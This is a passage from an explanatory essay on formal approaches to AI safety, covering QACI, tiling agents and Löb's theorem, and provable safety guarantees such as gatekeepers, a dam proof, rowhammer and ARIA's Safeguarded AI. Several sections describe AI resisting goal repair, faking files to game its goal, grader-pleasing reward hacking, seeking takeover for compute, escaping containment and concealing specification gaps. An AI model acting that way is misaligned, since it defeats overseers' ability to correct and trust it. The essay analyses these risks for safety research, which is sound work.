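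A week is very little time to decide what a superintelligence should do. But the formula gives each answer access to the location of the question file, so an answer can include further questions. On Friday, the researcher could save a formula that means "put my notes into Monday's file and use whatever I answer then". Her next counterfactual self would start with the notes and could do the same. A chain of 1,000 such weeks would add up to about 19 years of thought, though no version of her would remember more than the current week of it.

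### Guessing what the person would have written

An exact calculation would require simulating whole universes, which no computer could do. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake replies that people already make good guesses about questions like this. One example is whether a boy called Shinji is more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle. An exact answer would require the history of the universe up to that moment, but anyone who knows him can guess.

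People may be good at this only because their brains resemble his, as a character in the dialogue objects. The answer is that an AI could ask people for help. That seems right for an AI that is free to act, but Leake wants the first AI to influence the world only through its final output, so it couldn't ask anyone and would have to rely on its observation files. The unlimited oracle would make no mistakes about the researcher, but a real system might predict a plausible answer that she would never have given, which is another example of the gap between eventual and continuous alignment.

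The formula can also point to the wrong file. The post *QACI* describes two ways this can happen. In a "naive" mislocation, the programs pick out something that isn't the question file, and changing it produces meaningless results. In an adversarial one, someone fills the future with fake files to control the answer. This could be the AI itself, trying to get an easier problem, or distant aliens.

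Suppose the researcher's real answer gives action A a score of 0.8 and action B a score of 0.1, while the fake answers give A 0 and B 1. If the correct hypotheses have 90% of the weight and the fakes have the rest, A scores $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ and B scores $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19$, so A wins. If the correct hypotheses have only 50%, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.55. In this example, B wins once the fakes have a little over 41% of the weight.

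Leake and Persson defend against fakes in several ways. For each pair of programs, the formula uses the matching files that are closest in time, so fakes made much later should count for little. The two observation files, the signature and the preference for simple programs also make faking harder. But nobody has proved that the correct hypotheses end up with most of the weight, and the whole scheme depends on this. Leake, who posts on LessWrong as carado, calls "malignancy in the prior" a strong crux for designing goals. A *prior* is the set of weights that hypotheses have before any evidence, and it is malign if heavily weighted hypotheses contain agents trying to manipulate whoever uses it.

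### A wrong goal, faithfully pursued

A goal written as mathematics is precise, but it can still be the wrong goal. A system will pursue a misstated formula just as it would the intended one, and the proxy-goal result suggests that the outcome may get worse as the system gets more capable. For example, if someone mistakenly typed a minus sign in front of the score, the AI would look for the action with the lowest intended score.

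The argument for QACI is that its formula contains very little about values. The formula has to identify some files and a stretch of time, which are easier to get right than a list of everything people care about. If the researcher realises on Wednesday that she forgot about drinking water, she can add it, which the river machine's developers could not do once they had fixed its goal.

But this gives enormous power to whoever opens the file. A commenter on Orthogonal's post wrote that if the people in the interval were really pursuing "diamond-maximization", QACI would solve that. Defending the scheme requires claiming that good people would take the job seriously and that careful thought would lead them to good conclusions. That might be true, but it is a claim about psychology and ethics, and the mathematics in the rest of the scheme can't make it more certain. The researcher might also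 have moral views that she would never revise, however many weeks she had.

People can read a formula and argue about it before anything runs, which is a clear advantage over a trained network's goal. They could also test it in toy universes small enough to compute exactly, such as cellular automata, to see whether it finds the right file. QACI would need this kind of work. In Leake and Persson's account, the step that combines different answers into one score has a question mark over its assignment sign, meaning "maybe define this way, but i'm not sure". They give averaging as the simple option, but would consider a bargaining rule that makes it harder for the scoring functions to threaten one another.

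Some people would rather not need such a goal. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that any flaw is dangerous in a system that optimises extremely hard for long-term outcomes, but argues that nobody needs to build one. This is most convincing for systems of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research without pursuing any grand goal. Orthogonal disagrees because it thinks only an AI that improves itself to "unfathomable capabilities" and leaves human control could save the world. Anyone who doubts that has much less reason to risk using a formula that nobody can correct after launch.

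### Other proposals, and where the work stands

Several other proposals are related to QACI. June Ku's *metaethical AI* tries to describe ethics itself mathematically, by working out ideal values from a model of human brains. Vanessa Kosoy's *PreDCA* would have an AI identify its "precursor", the human agent who came before it, and act on that person's values. It needs true names for causality and agency as well as for the precursor, and Kosoy did not design it as a formal goal of Leake's kind. Leake's *insulated goal-programs* would give the AI the goal of running a program that people expect to contain good worlds eventually. This needs a true name only for running a program, but most of the difficulty then lies in choosing the program.

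In its founding statement, Orthogonal said it expected significant progress within "months to years". *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) names two people working on QACI, Leake and Julia Persson. It lists one output for the year and $55,000 of announced funding. It found no published critiques, but this may only be because few people had studied the formulas closely.

The following year's edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covers work through November 2025. QACI is not among the nine research agendas on its *Theory* page. Kosoy's broader programme, a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned, is listed with six outputs and an estimated three full-time researchers. Arb Research, which produced the review, warns that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against their relevance. Still, QACI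 looks much less active than in 2023, and as of late 2026 no AI pursues a formula like QACI's.

Other researchers still want such a formula. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to train networks against explanations of their own workings. It lists "something to align to" among the ingredients it needs, meaning a mathematically well-defined function that scores the goodness of a model's outputs or of states of the world. Like QACI's score, this function could be slow and impractical.

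### Building a system that pursues the formula

Even a perfect formula would be useless without a way to make an AI pursue it, and no known training method does that. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and nobody can calculate the score QACI defines. Developers could train a system on their own estimates of that score, but the system might learn to please whoever made the estimates, much as later copies of o3 sided with their grader.

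Leake replies that the AI only has to do its best at a mathematical problem. It doesn't have to care about people, or even know that the formula describes the world it is in. This requirement seems less far-fetched in 2026, now that Alpöge has used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But developers can train a system to find proofs because a checker can tell good proofs from bad ones, and there is no checker for a guess about what a researcher would have written in a week that never happened.

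Orthogonal doesn't expect today's methods to work, and wants researchers to design a new kind of AI around its goal from the start, using current systems as assistants. Leake argues that nobody alive should expect to have seen a published design for such a powerful agent, because people would die shortly after one was published. This argument is strange, and even if it is correct, it only removes a reason to think the problem is hard. It gives no reason to think anyone can solve it in time. Leake doubts that the plan would save more than half of possible futures, "or maybe even >10%".

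The proposed system is a "one-shot AI", which outputs a single action, such as a command for a Linux computer, and then stops. The action's score depends on a fixed mathematical formula, so the AI can't raise it by tampering with anything, just as nobody can change the millionth digit of pi. This would rule out the usual kind of reward hacking, but it wouldn't stop the AI from wanting more computers to calculate with. Leake says that such an AI would, if it could, take over the world and kill everyone to get them. People would have to seal it off so completely that it could affect the world only through its chosen action. The plan therefore relies on containing a very capable system, at least for a while, and the people who build the container would have to foresee how the AI could escape.

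Leake expects the one action to be building and launching a better AI. This is a guess about what the AI would do, and a formal goal was supposed to make such guesses unnecessary. An AI that found it hard to build a trustworthy successor might choose something more direct, such as a new piece of biotechnology. If Leake is right, however, the final outcome depends on the successor.

### Approving a successor

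A system with a formal goal has a good reason to pass it on, because a successor with a different goal would probably score badly by that goal. Instrumental convergence, which makes a system with a bad goal resist correction, would protect a good goal in the same way. Copying the goal is also easy because a formula is text. The system can compare the successor's copy with its own bit by bit, which nobody can do with a goal spread across a network's weights. It is harder to know that the successor will pursue the formula it holds.

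Vinge's principle applies to AI systems as well as people, so a builder can't approve a smarter successor's actions one at a time. According to Arbital, the successor's perceptions, thoughts and actions can appear in the builder's reasoning only inside quantifiers, so the builder needs a general statement such as "every action that the successor takes will be harmless". A *tiling agent* is a system that can approve successors like itself, which can then approve their own. The name comes from the way the pattern repeats, like tiles on a floor. No procedure can judge every possible successor, but a builder needs only one successor that it can approve.

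The simplest model of such a system acts only on what it can prove. Let $T$ be its theory, meaning its axioms and rules of proof, and let $\Box\varphi$ mean "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Suppose that the successor uses the same theory and takes an action only if $T$ proves the action harmless. To approve the successor, the builder has to prove

$$\forall a:\; \Box\,\text{Harmless}(a) \rightarrow \text{Harmless}(a).$$

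This means that any action $T$ proves harmless really is harmless. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that $T$ can prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ only if it also proves $\varphi$ itself, even though this implication seems like the least anyone should believe about their own standard of proof.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referring sentence, much like the program that ran a checker on its own code. Logicians can construct a sentence $\psi$ that amounts to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". Assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Then $T$ can reason as follows:

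1. Suppose that $T$ proves $\psi$. Then $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$", because that is what $\psi$ amounts to.
2. $T$ can also check its own proof of $\psi$, so it proves that it proves $\psi$. Putting this together with step 1, $T$ proves $\varphi$.
3. By the assumption, $\varphi$ is then true. So if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$.
4. The last sentence of step 3 is $\psi$. $T$ has therefore proved $\psi$.
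5. Since $T$ has proved $\psi$, step 3 gives $\varphi$.

Now let $\varphi$ be "closing every tap in the valley is harmless". The general statement the builder needs covers every action, including this one. If $T$ proved it, $T$ would also prove that closing the taps is harmless, and the same for every other action. So a theory that never proves falsehoods can't prove that it is trustworthy in this sense, and the builder can't approve a successor that reasons as well as it does.

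Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013, and researchers have found several partial solutions. One is to give the builder a stronger theory than its successor. If each numbered theory includes the axiom that the theory one number below it is sound, a builder using theory 100 can approve a successor that uses theory 99, which can approve one that uses theory 98. But each successor must use a weaker theory than its builder, and the sequence ends after 100 handovers.

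Another solution limits every guarantee to an unspecified number of steps, $\kappa$. A builder that has to prevent harm for $\kappa$ steps needs a successor that prevents it for the remaining $\kappa - 1$, and a theory can consistently include an axiom that allows this much trust. All the generations can then use the same theory. However, the guarantee covers only a finite number of steps, and that number can't be determined within the theory.

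Researchers have also tried replacing proof with probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI published a method called *logical induction*, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. Because Löb's theorem is about proof, a system that is only very confident can come to trust its own later judgments. Their results mostly concern the method's long-run behaviour, so they don't establish how reliable it is by a particular date.

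These solutions can't simply make trust easier, because too much trust is also a problem. For example, a system that has to press a button at some point might reason that its successor will either press the button or prove that a later successor will, so it can safely leave the job to its successor. If every successor reasons the same way, the button never gets pressed.

An outside checker that never changes, like the one that approves each new version only with a proof, avoids the obstacle for fixed rules such as the limit of 50,000 bottles. People trust the checker's axioms without requiring it to prove them sound. It is much harder to see how this would work for a goal like QACI's, because the checker would need a proof that each version makes good guesses about the researcher.

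Today's AIs don't decide what to do by searching for proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent them from building successors. But the problem it raises shows that even in a very simple model, people don't fully understand what would justify one system in trusting a smarter one. Work on this continues on a small scale. The 2025 review lists one researcher working on tiling agents, Abram Demski, and four outputs.

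### Small errors over many handovers

Suppose that each handover preserves the goal with a probability of 99.9%, that the failures are independent, and that nothing ever repairs a damaged goal. The probability that the goal survives 1,000 handovers is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

A builder who is rightly 99.9% confident at each of 1,000 steps should therefore expect the goal to be lost more often than not. At 99% per step, the goal survives about 0.004% of the time. For a 99% chance of surviving all 1,000 steps, each step must be about 99.999% reliable. By the rule of three, testers would need around 300,000 handovers without a failure to show that.

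The same calculation applies inside QACI. If the AI predicts each of the researcher's counterfactual weeks correctly 99.9% of the time, it gets all of a 1,000-week chain right about 37% of the time. A wrong prediction may not matter much if the researcher would have spotted the mistake in her notes a week later, but it may also change what she is trying to do.

Real errors need not be independent. If all the handovers use the same method and the method is sound, the thousandth may be as safe as the first. Shared flaws can also increase the risk. The 2025 review describes a concern that early problems could cascade because later models learn partly from the outputs of earlier ones.

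Repair makes the most difference. Suppose each handover still damages a sound goal 0.1% of the time, but half of damaged goals are repaired before the next one. In the long run, the goal is sound about 99.8% of the time, however many handovers there are. One output in the 2025 review's list on tiling agents treats alignment during self-improvement as a feedback control problem, which fits this arithmetic. But if people make the repairs, a system with a damaged goal has a reason to resist repair, and if it succeeds, the chance that the goal is still sound after 1,000 handovers falls back to 37%.

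## Proving a bound on harm

Someone deciding whether to run a dangerous system mostly wants to know that it won't cause a disaster, so they may not need to define everything people value. A few disasters are easier to define. Dalrymple and colleagues propose defining the harm and then proving that its probability stays below a limit. They call a system with such a proof *guaranteed safe AI*.

The proof can cover everything a system will ever do, or a single output, such as a program or plan. To check outputs one at a time, developers would put a *gatekeeper* between the system and the world. The gatekeeper would let an output through only if it came with a valid proof. Either way, the guarantee has three parts: a world model, a specification and a *verifier*, which establishes how likely the system is to break the specification if the world model is right.

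### A proof about a reservoir

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam after a storm. The water is 20 centimetres below the rim, and the AI must lower it a few metres to its usual level. Hydrologists supply the world model, which covers an approved range of gate settings. In the model, at any of these settings, the water rises by 1 centimetre in the next hour with a probability of at most one third, and otherwise falls by 1 centimetre. The specification requires a less than one-in-a-million chance that the water reaches the rim before it returns to its usual level.

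The verifier can confirm this by giving the water a score of $2^{-d}$ when it is $d$ centimetres below the rim. The score is 1 at the rim. It doubles when the water rises by a centimetre and halves when the water falls by one. If the water rises as often as the model allows, the average score an hour later is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 2 \cdot 2^{-d} + \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2^{-d} = 2^{-d},$$

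the same as before. If the water rises less often, the average falls. So the average score never goes above its starting value of $2^{-20}$. Every run that reaches the rim ends with a score of 1, and no score is negative, so the probability of reaching the rim is at most $2^{-20}$, or about 1 in 1,050,000.

This proof holds for any AI, including one whose goal is to make the dam overflow, as long as the AI can only choose among the approved gate settings. But the specification allows the AI to keep the water below the rim by opening the gates so far that the river sweeps away a campsite downstream.

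### How strong each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Their scales have six to eleven levels.

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A model of causes that experts have fully audited | None, because the rule holds in every possible world |
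| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | A hand-written rule about one limited property | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The reservoir example has a mediocre world model and a mediocre specification, and its excellent verifier can't make up for them. If the hydrologists are wrong about the rain, a shorter proof won't prevent the campsite from flooding.

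People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing things that each person might do and proving that the specification holds for all of them. The reservoir proof treats rain the same way, covering every rate up to one third. A longer list makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to prove, and a proof becomes impossible if the list includes the night watchman blowing up the dam with dynamite.

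They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely. The machine that managed the river could always raise its score by sending more water to the farms, but a gate controller that has met the one-in-a-million limit gets no credit for going further. This removes one incentive to exploit gaps in the specification. The AI may still have a different goal of its own, in which case it will exploit those gaps anyway.

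### Where the risk goes

The one-in-a-million figure holds only inside the model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, such as a crack in the dam, and that an omission of this kind leads to a flood 10% of the time. The real risk is then

$$0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.001,$$

or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of it comes from the omission.

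| Proved limit | Chance of an important omission | Real risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 1 in 500,000 |

Making the proof a thousand times stronger doesn't change the real risk, but ten times more confidence in the model cuts it by a factor of ten. No theorem gives the 1% or the 10%. People have to estimate them from how often similar models have been wrong, which is hard for an unprecedented system because few similar models exist.

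The 10% figure also holds only if the omission causes harm by chance. A highly superhuman system trying to cause a flood would look for a crack. If it always found a crack when there was one, the risk would be 1 in 100.

A model can also include everything important but contain a wrong number. If the water rises 40% of the time rather than one third of the time, the chance of it reaching the rim is about 1 in 3,300, which is 300 times the proved limit.

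Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a model that might fail at any moment. If the chance of an error is at most $\epsilon$ in each of $n$ steps, a system that provably meets its specification under the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If the chance of an error is 1 in 10,000 each hour, this bound is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A monitor could also compare the model's predictions with what happens. Under the model, the water has at most a 1 in 729 chance of rising for six hours in a row, so if that happened, the monitor could hand control of the gates to a simpler backup controller. Monitoring helps more with slow failures than with a single irreversible act.

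As with failure rates in testing, small risks add up over many uses. If a gatekeeper approves 10,000 plans a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the chance of any harm in the year can be as high as 1%.

### Rowhammer

Computer memory provides a real example of an omission. Programmers usually think of a memory chip as a table of 0s and 1s that change only when a program writes to them. The most common kind of chip stores each bit in a cell as a tiny electric charge, which leaks away, so the chip restores it many times a second. In 2014 researchers showed that a program can read the same rows of cells so often that neighbouring cells lose or gain charge before the chip restores them, and some of their bits flip. Attackers can use this effect, known as *rowhammer*, to change data that their programs have no permission to access.

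Suppose the computer in the bottle factory stores the limit of 50,000 as a binary number. One flipped bit can turn it into 115,536. As with the uncounted pallets, the proof is still correct, but the warehouse can fill with more than twice as many bottles as the owner allowed. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware.

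Steve Omohundro, one of their co-authors, discussed rowhammer in the debate under Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Denser chips have made the problem worse, and he thinks attackers are beating the fixes designed so far. He wants a formal model of the electrical effect and of every memory access pattern that causes it. AI would then rewrite programs so that they provably never produce those patterns. Ideally, manufacturers would build chips that provably behave like the table of 0s and 1s.

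That might well solve rowhammer, which people now understand. But an engineer who had never heard of the effect could not have put it in the model, and nobody knows how many similar effects a highly superhuman system would find.

### Dickson's objections

Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His main example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of Mars missions had failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounted for about 20% of the failure risk. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

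Dickson also thinks the worst threats are too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that the risk from a DNA sequence stays below a limit, but Dickson says that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need starting measurements, and Google researchers' map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares a similar demand to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

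One reader called Dickson's example a straw man, because a useful guarantee can be much narrower. Omohundro suggests a DNA synthesiser that makes only sequences with a digital signature from a regulator. A proof about this machine would involve cryptography and tamper sensors, and wouldn't need a model of the human body. This seems a good answer, but it leaves the regulator to judge which sequences are dangerous. If the regulator signs a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it, even though the proof is correct.

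Omohundro also pointed out that engineers can prove things about a physical system without simulating it. For instance, the total energy of an ideal weight on a spring never changes, which limits how far the weight can move. The score for the reservoir works similarly. Another reader doubted that anything so simple exists for a mind made of neural networks. Omohundro agreed that such a mind's behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still prove that it stays within set limits.

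To show that models can be good enough, Omohundro gave the example of bridges, which mostly stay up because engineers follow well-tested rules. A computer could check a proof that a new design follows all of them. A reader objected that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still make it collapse. Omohundro accepted that today's engineering rules probably wouldn't work against powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover everything a specified class of adversaries could do. But people find it difficult to specify what a cognitively uncontainable adversary could do.

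The hardest case for supporters of proof in the debate concerned ordinary software. People can prove that a program resists attack, because they need to describe only the program and what it must keep doing. Proving that the program is harmless to everyone else is much harder. A reader asked how anybody could write a specification that rules out a series of normal-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody's database server. The specification would have to describe everything the program might damage, including flaws nobody has found. A gatekeeper can avoid the problem by blocking all contact with outside servers, but this also blocks most of what people want an AI agent to do.

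Dickson and his critics also disagreed about how strong a guarantee has to be. One reader objected that guaranteed safe AI requires only a limit on the probability of harm, and that this limit can be above zero. Dickson replied that when an adversary is looking for weaknesses, a limit is not much use unless it is very close to zero. He suspected that even a guarantee with 50% confidence would take nearly as much modelling as one close to 100%. The reservoir example supports him. Starting 10 centimetres below the rim gives a limit of about 1 in 1,000, and starting 20 centimetres below gives one in a million, but both need the same model of the rain.

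Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to the worry that the world is too complex to model. They argued that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This clever argument has a gap, because a system trying to escape only needs to predict what will happen on one route out, while a proof that it can't escape has to cover every route. It may also be impossible for anyone to read the system's own model.

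Their other, more convincing reply is that every way of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and with a world model those assumptions are at least written down where other people can challenge them.

### What people can verify now

One of the best-known pieces of verified software is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. In 2009 its developers proved that the code, about 8,700 lines in the programming language C, does what its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took roughly 20 person-years. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes how the US defence research agency DARPA later used seL4 and other verified components in real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. They withstood sustained attack by a team of testers.

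Verifying much larger programs has been infeasible. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines, so if the work grew in proportion to the code, verifying it would take about 70,000 person-years. Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with program size.

Chip designers verify important pieces and test the rest. In a 2023 project, a computer took seven and a half hours to prove that a division circuit was correct. Engineers have also verified parts of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid collisions, on the assumption that the aircraft respond properly and have no mechanical trouble.

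*Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an online guide, puts the limit of formal verification for neural networks at about a million units in special cases. The properties people can verify at such sizes are narrow. A typical one is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, won't change the network's answer. Even a complete proof of this doesn't establish how the network will respond to a different photograph. Local robustness also doesn't rule out harmful answers from a large language model, which can give them in response to inputs nobody has altered.

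Verifiers can handle larger networks by overestimating the range of each unit's output. Take the two-unit network that computes $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$, whose output never exceeds 1. If $x$ is between 1 and 2, the first unit outputs something from 1 to 2 and the second something from 0 to 1. A verifier that treats these ranges as independent has to allow for an output of $2 - 0 = 2$. If it cuts the range of $x$ into ten equal pieces and repeats the calculation for each, the upper bound falls to 1.1, which is valid but still slightly too high. But the overestimates tend to grow from layer to layer, and cutting the range of each of the 784 pixels in a small image into ten pieces would produce $10^{784}$ cases.

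Researchers can also train a second network to find a certificate like the reservoir's score. Ammann considers these *neural certificates* promising for systems such as power grids, because a certificate is much easier to check than to find. Researchers can also try to replace the network with an algorithm they can prove correct. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method studied the network and wrote out its algorithm in Python, and the researchers then proved that the algorithm correctly adds any numbers, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example, and most tasks people use large networks for are nothing like addition.

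### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has been trying to make such guarantees practical since 2024. The original plan for its Safeguarded AI programme was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

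Part of the money was for a team that would train specialised AI to do the modelling and proving. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the competition to choose that team. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway.

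By May 2026 Ammann was directing the programme, and her new thesis reported that ARIA had moved the £18 million set aside for training AI into *tooling*, meaning open-source software that lets large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and lets people inspect them. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme turned instead to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The parts of these systems once communicated over private wires and now often use the internet.

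ARIA dropped the training plan because AI was improving faster than expected, and gave up on reaching early agreement about gatekeepers for political reasons. Neither decision shows that the mathematics failed. But the programme, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates on verifying things that AI builds, and no longer on getting the world to put powerful AI behind a gatekeeper. A verified firewall would close off one way for a highly superhuman system to do harm, and would also protect against human attackers, but it wouldn't put a bound on the total harm such a system might do.

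The programme assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without people having to trust them blindly, but Ammann says that how much they can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. She also lists one of Dickson's objections as an unsolved problem, which is that someone given a proof about a machine needs a reason to believe that it describes the machine in front of them.

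### Cheap proofs and hard specifications

Dalrymple bet that AI would soon get much better at proofs, and a year later he seems to have been right. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude has about 17 million lines, 85 times as many as the proof for seL4. The proofs are in different languages, so the comparison is rough, but writing anything that long by hand would be a huge undertaking.

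AI is well suited to this work because the checker rejects invalid proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that writes the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. The checker also gives developers a training signal that is harder to cheat than ordinary software tests. If AI cut the labour needed for verification by a factor of a thousand, the estimate for Linux would fall from 70,000 person-years to 70.

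But someone would still have to write the specification for Linux, and making proofs easier wouldn't help the campsite below the dam. As proofs get longer and people stop reading them, they have to rely on the specification, the assumptions and the checker instead. Ammann expects specifications and assumptions to need the most careful human attention. Six checkers accepted Karazoupis's false version of Goldbach's conjecture, which shows how a wrong statement can pass. In the error budget, a 1% chance of a bad specification counts as much as a 1% chance of a bad model if both lead to harm equally often.

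AI may be able to help here too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates disagree. The last use seems especially helpful, because most people can judge a concrete case more easily than a formula. Anyone who saw a simulation of the gates flooding the campsite would know what to add to the specification. However, this depends on the AI finding the case and showing it to somebody, and a system whose own goals were served by the gap might not.

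Some evidence also suggests that models are poor judges of safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave leading models pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments and asked which was better. The correct answers came from ten experienced researchers, who scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final set contained 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was confident and had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Most of the others did about as well as guessing, and the worst scored around 41%.

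Baig and colleagues found two causes. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. On pairs written for the same question, removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points. A reviewer would make a similar mistake by approving a specification because it matched the request, without checking whether the request had left something out.

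Other researchers would have agreed with the chosen answers an estimated 77% of the time, even after Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest cases. Before any discussion or filtering, agreement was 53%, barely better than chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The results are only indirect evidence about noticing gaps in a specification, which is a different skill from choosing a promising experiment.

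*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to it. The study paired experiments from published machine learning papers with versions that had a deliberate flaw in the method. A model got a pair right only if it picked the sound version in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5, which was near chance on the safety proposals, got 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs right. An estimated 14% of the pairs were invalid, which may account for some of its errors.

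Models are therefore much better at finding a planted mistake when they have the correct version beside it than at judging what is worth doing. A person reviewing a new specification has no correct version to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues also found that models favoured flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. A formal specification for the dam could appear to have all three qualities and still leave out the campsite.

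## Deciding whether a formal guarantee is needed

Someone who wants a proof before anybody runs a powerful AI system may mean that running it without one would be irresponsible, or that doing so would almost certainly end in catastrophe. The first claim can be true even if catastrophe is unlikely, just as overtaking on a blind bend is irresponsible even though drivers who do it usually get home. If the second claim is true, whoever runs the system is like a driver heading for a cliff, who needs to stop and wouldn't be helped by a proof about the brakes.

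Whether running the system is irresponsible depends on what people stand to gain and lose. Suppose it will save 8 million lives if it works and kill all 8 billion people if it fails. Counting only those lives, expected deaths equal expected lives saved when the probability of failure is about 1 in 1,000. But people can usually run the system later instead. If waiting a year would remove the danger, but 800,000 of the 8 million would die in the meantime, the acceptable risk of running it today falls to about 1 in 10,000. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept far less risk. Even then, people need a proof only if no other evidence can make them confident enough that the risk is that low.

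In the usual argument for near-certain catastrophe, a system able to change the whole world will make it either much better or much worse, and few of the goals it might have are good for people, so only a proof could rule out all the bad ones. If 1 in 1,000 possible goals were good, a developer who picked one at random would need something close to a proof. But developers try to train good goals in, and ordinary evidence can change the odds a lot. Three independent observations, each ten times as likely if the goal is good, would raise the probability of a good goal from 1 in 1,000 to about one half. Three more would raise it to 99.9%. A test that a system with bad goals would be just as likely to pass, though, doesn't change the odds at all. The argument works only if evaluation awareness, or something like it, makes nearly all the available evidence this uninformative.

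### The case that only a proof will do

Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark think proof is probably the only way to avoid existential risk from AI. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes deploying advanced AI only as code that comes with a proof that it meets its specification, on hardware that can run nothing else. People would write the specifications with help from AI. AI could write the code and the proof, but never the proof checker. Neural networks would still discover useful algorithms, but most deployed code would be ordinary software, because networks are too messy to verify easily.

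Their main argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying some axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has only finitely many states. So if it can't be proved that a computer will never do something, there must be some way to make the computer do it, and a powerful enough adversary may find that way.

The theorem is correct, but it covers proofs of any length, and the shortest proof that a system is safe may be far too long for anybody to write down. A system may therefore be safe even though nobody has found a proof. There may also be a way to break a rule, but one that no adversary could realistically find. For example, nobody can prove that a burglar who doesn't know the code will never open a digital lock, because the burglar might guess it. With a 128-bit code, the chance of a correct guess is about 1 in $3 \times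 10^{38}$, and people sensibly rely on that. Tegmark and Omohundro also rely on a correct guess being unlikely, since their plan uses cryptographic signatures, which an attacker could guess.

Their other argument, which doesn't need the theorem, is that without a proof people have to rely on evidence, and a clever adversary can manufacture evidence but not a valid proof of something false. This seems to be the best reason for wanting a proof, though it matters much less for a system that has no motive to deceive anyone.

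### Expecting disaster without asking for a proof

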